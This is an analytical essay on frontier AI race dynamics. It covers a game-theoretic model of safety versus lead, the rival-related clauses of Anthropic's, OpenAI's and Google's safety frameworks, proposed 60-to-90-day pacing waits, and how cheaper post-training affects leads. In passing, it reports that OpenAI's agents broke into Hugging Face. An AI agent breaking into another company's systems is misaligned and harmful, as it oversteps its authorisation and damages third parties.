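Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.9, the rival has 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4. The rival can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, which leaves it with less than a 10 percent chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 0.2 with a probability of one half, which is worth 0.1. Racing doesn't pay, so the leader can keep its precautions. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the rival would do better by cutting corners and winning. In general,

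winner's safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the lead is 0.4 and the risk of a disaster is 50 percent. Halving the lead would raise the risk to 75 percent. A lead of 0.8 would be enough for complete safety, and the leader could lose anything beyond that without harm.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a limit µ. They looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

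| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, while adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

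Less intuitively, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to give up precautions to stay ahead. AI developers are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test scores, though they keep some of their strongest models private. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes trust and agreements between teams harder.

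Cheap post-training would be dangerous in this model if it brought the developers' capabilities closer together. For example, if it halved µ to 0.5, the risk with two teams, full enmity and public capabilities would rise from 67 to 83 percent.

The model assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause harm, whereas a real follower can release an unsafe AI model without ever taking the lead. It also assumes that each unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit. If every team could get k times as much safety for the same loss of speed, the winner's safety would be k × lead / enmity by the same reasoning. With k = 2, half the lead would give as much safety as before. The cheap fixes that Claude Sonnet 5 found for an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 may raise k, at least for failures that developers already know how to measure.

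The teams in the model can also use a lead only for safety, whereas a real developer can use it to win customers or to start on its next AI system. The model therefore shows how much caution a lead allows, but not how much a developer will choose.

### What the safety rules allow when a rival is careless

The three leading American developers have each written down how they will treat dangerous capabilities, and all three take account of what rivals do.

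Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer includes that commitment. Anthropic explains the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

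Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are part of a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
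- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

A rival with a comparable model and poor safeguards fits neither description. Anthropic's policy then doesn't require it to wait, although the company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic may also go ahead in a high-risk industry partly because its own models add little to the danger, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve that decision, and Anthropic must explain how its capabilities and precautions compare with its competitors'.

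A careless follower can end Anthropic's promise to delay by coming close enough, which gives it more influence than its products alone would. It is unclear how close it must come, because Anthropic does not define a "significant lead" in months or any other unit.

OpenAI's rule, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns safeguards rather than delay. The framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the same area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

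Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The conditions are fairly strict and stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level, but the clause still makes the least careful developer the reference point. The clause may not survive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

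Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the loosest wording. When a model becomes capable enough to help with serious misuse, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept security for the model's weights that only matches what others apply to similar models. The passage does not include OpenAI's conditions about announcing the change or staying ahead of the rival. But the comparison is only one of several considerations, and Google does not list it among its examples of what to consider when releasing models that could speed up AI research.

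This argument has some merit, because one company's refusals prevent few attacks if anyone can download a model that helps with them. But it applies only to abilities that the rival's model has. The best open-weight models are four to eight months behind, so no unprotected model matches a leader's newest one on the day it comes out. A careless follower could give the leader a reason to relax the safeguards on its older models first. If cheap post-training shortened the lag, that reason would apply to newer models sooner.

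### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would slow all frontier developers together. Two of its five principles concern speed: pacing the frontier as a whole, and preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human involvement. The other three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

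AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes the proposed speed limit as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks a halt is infeasible and might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

A wait of two to three months is shorter than the lag of the open-weight models. Even if the wait stopped all progress, a leader seven months ahead would still be four or five months ahead. In practice the company would lose less time, since its researchers and older models could keep working.

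Repeated waits would add up, though. Suppose the law required one 90-day wait a year of American developers, and Chinese developers had no such rule. If each wait cost the leader three full months of progress, a seven-month lead would last

7 / 3 ≈ 2.3 years

If other work made up for two thirds of the loss, the lead would last seven years. Followers would also have less to copy from a slower leader, which would make the lead last longer. Cheaper post-training would shorten the lead if it helped followers more than the leader. If a follower gained an extra month each year, the lead would be gone in under two years without the other work, and in three and a half years with it.

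A law would make all American developers wait, so their order would stay much the same. A company that waited alone could lose its place to an American rival only weeks behind. This may be why Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

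David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. The charge is somewhat plausible for the audits and resident evaluators, since a rich company can absorb their cost more easily than a small one. The wait is harder to explain this way, because it would bind the developer with the strongest model first and give those behind it time to catch up. Yet a leader might like a rule that slows everyone down together, because a close rival could then no longer overtake it by accepting more risk.

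Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a similar doubt about Amodei's first essay in September. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But he mainly objected to the industry policing itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and he called an unregulated race a recipe for the worst outcomes.

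### When everyone's post-training gets cheaper

Cheap post-training does not necessarily erode the lead if the leader and its rival can both use it. The lead is the difference between the two developers, and the one with the better base model also gains from the method.

An invented example shows when the lead holds. The leader's base model scores 150 on some index of capability and the follower's scores 144. Each tenfold increase in post-training adds 4 points:

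gain = 4 · log₁₀(m · spending)

Spending is in millions of dollars, and m is how much post-training a dollar buys relative to today. The leader spends $100 million and the follower $10 million. A new method then makes post-training ten times cheaper, so m rises from 1 to 10.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | 150 + 8 = 158 | 144 + 4 = 148 | 10 points |
| Ten times cheaper, no limit on the gain | 150 + 12 = 162 | 144 + 8 = 152 | 10 points |
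| Ten times cheaper, gain limited to 8 points | 150 + 8 = 158 | 144 + 8 = 152 | 6 points |

In the second row, both developers gain 4 points, so the lead doesn't change. This holds for a saving of any size, because multiplying both budgets by the same number adds the same amount to both scores.

In the third row, post-training can bring out at most 8 points of ability in either base model. The leader had already reached that limit, so only the follower improves. At the frontier's recent pace of about 1.2 points a month, the lead falls from eight months to five. In the race model, a winner that was not already completely safe would lose two fifths of its safety.

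The remaining 6 points come from the base models, so cheaper post-training can't remove them. The leader also now needs only $10 million to get the full 8 points, and it can spend the other $90 million, roughly the estimated GPU cost of GPT-5, on a better base model. If that bought 4 more points, the gap would return to 10, but a new pre-training run takes months, and the follower would be closer in the meantime.

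Real skills seem to fall into both cases. GLM-5.2 has almost caught up on public maths and science tests, where the best models are near the maximum score, but it is still far behind on CAISI's private programming test, where there is more room to improve. Developers are still increasing their spending on post-training, so they presumably expect further gains from it. The lead is therefore most at risk in skills where the leaders have little left to gain, and these skills no longer set them apart from rivals.

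The two developers may not benefit equally from a saving, either. A follower can copy published methods and learn from the leader's stronger models. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so supervision by weaker models is more valuable to it in that respect. A method such as Direct-OPD may also save the leader more, because its models are larger. A leader that discovers a cheaper method and keeps it secret would increase its lead.

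Cheaper post-training shrinks the lead if the leader has already gained most of what post-training can offer, or if the follower adopts the cheaper method first. Otherwise, the leader keeps the advantage of its better base model.

### Whether leads pay for caution

Amodei believes that a careful developer should be ahead. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", such a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and its rivals then adopt them to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works from any position but works better from the front. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The race model partly supports him, because in it a developer without a lead cannot slow down and still win.

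Others think that developers mostly use a lead to go faster. According to the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, nobody seems willing to slow the race. Amodei partly concedes the point, saying that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A stronger model gives competitors something to match, and its developer can use it to build the next one. If leads usually speed up development in this way, a follower that closes the gap does little harm to safety.

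Developers' public statements favour caution. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026, even if it meant somewhat less growth. The companies' actions are better evidence, and a few are known.

In August, OpenAI found early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in computer security. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also expanded its monitoring, which Constantin reports required about 20 percent more computation. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, its first for any model, in *Path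 to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

OpenAI gave up time and money to do this, but it did so just after its agents had attacked another company, when it was under pressure to act. The episode shows that a leading developer will slow down after a serious failure. It is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down merely because its lead allowed it to.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test because the company chose it without being legally required to. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Greenblatt's plan for using a lead on safety assumes two to nine months. A delay in pre-training also does not by itself mean anyone spends the time on safety research.

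Anthropic could still have accepted this delay if a follower had cut its lead over the open-weight models by a month or two. A cut like that could matter more to a developer that tried one of the longer plans, or to one with another frontier developer a few weeks behind it.
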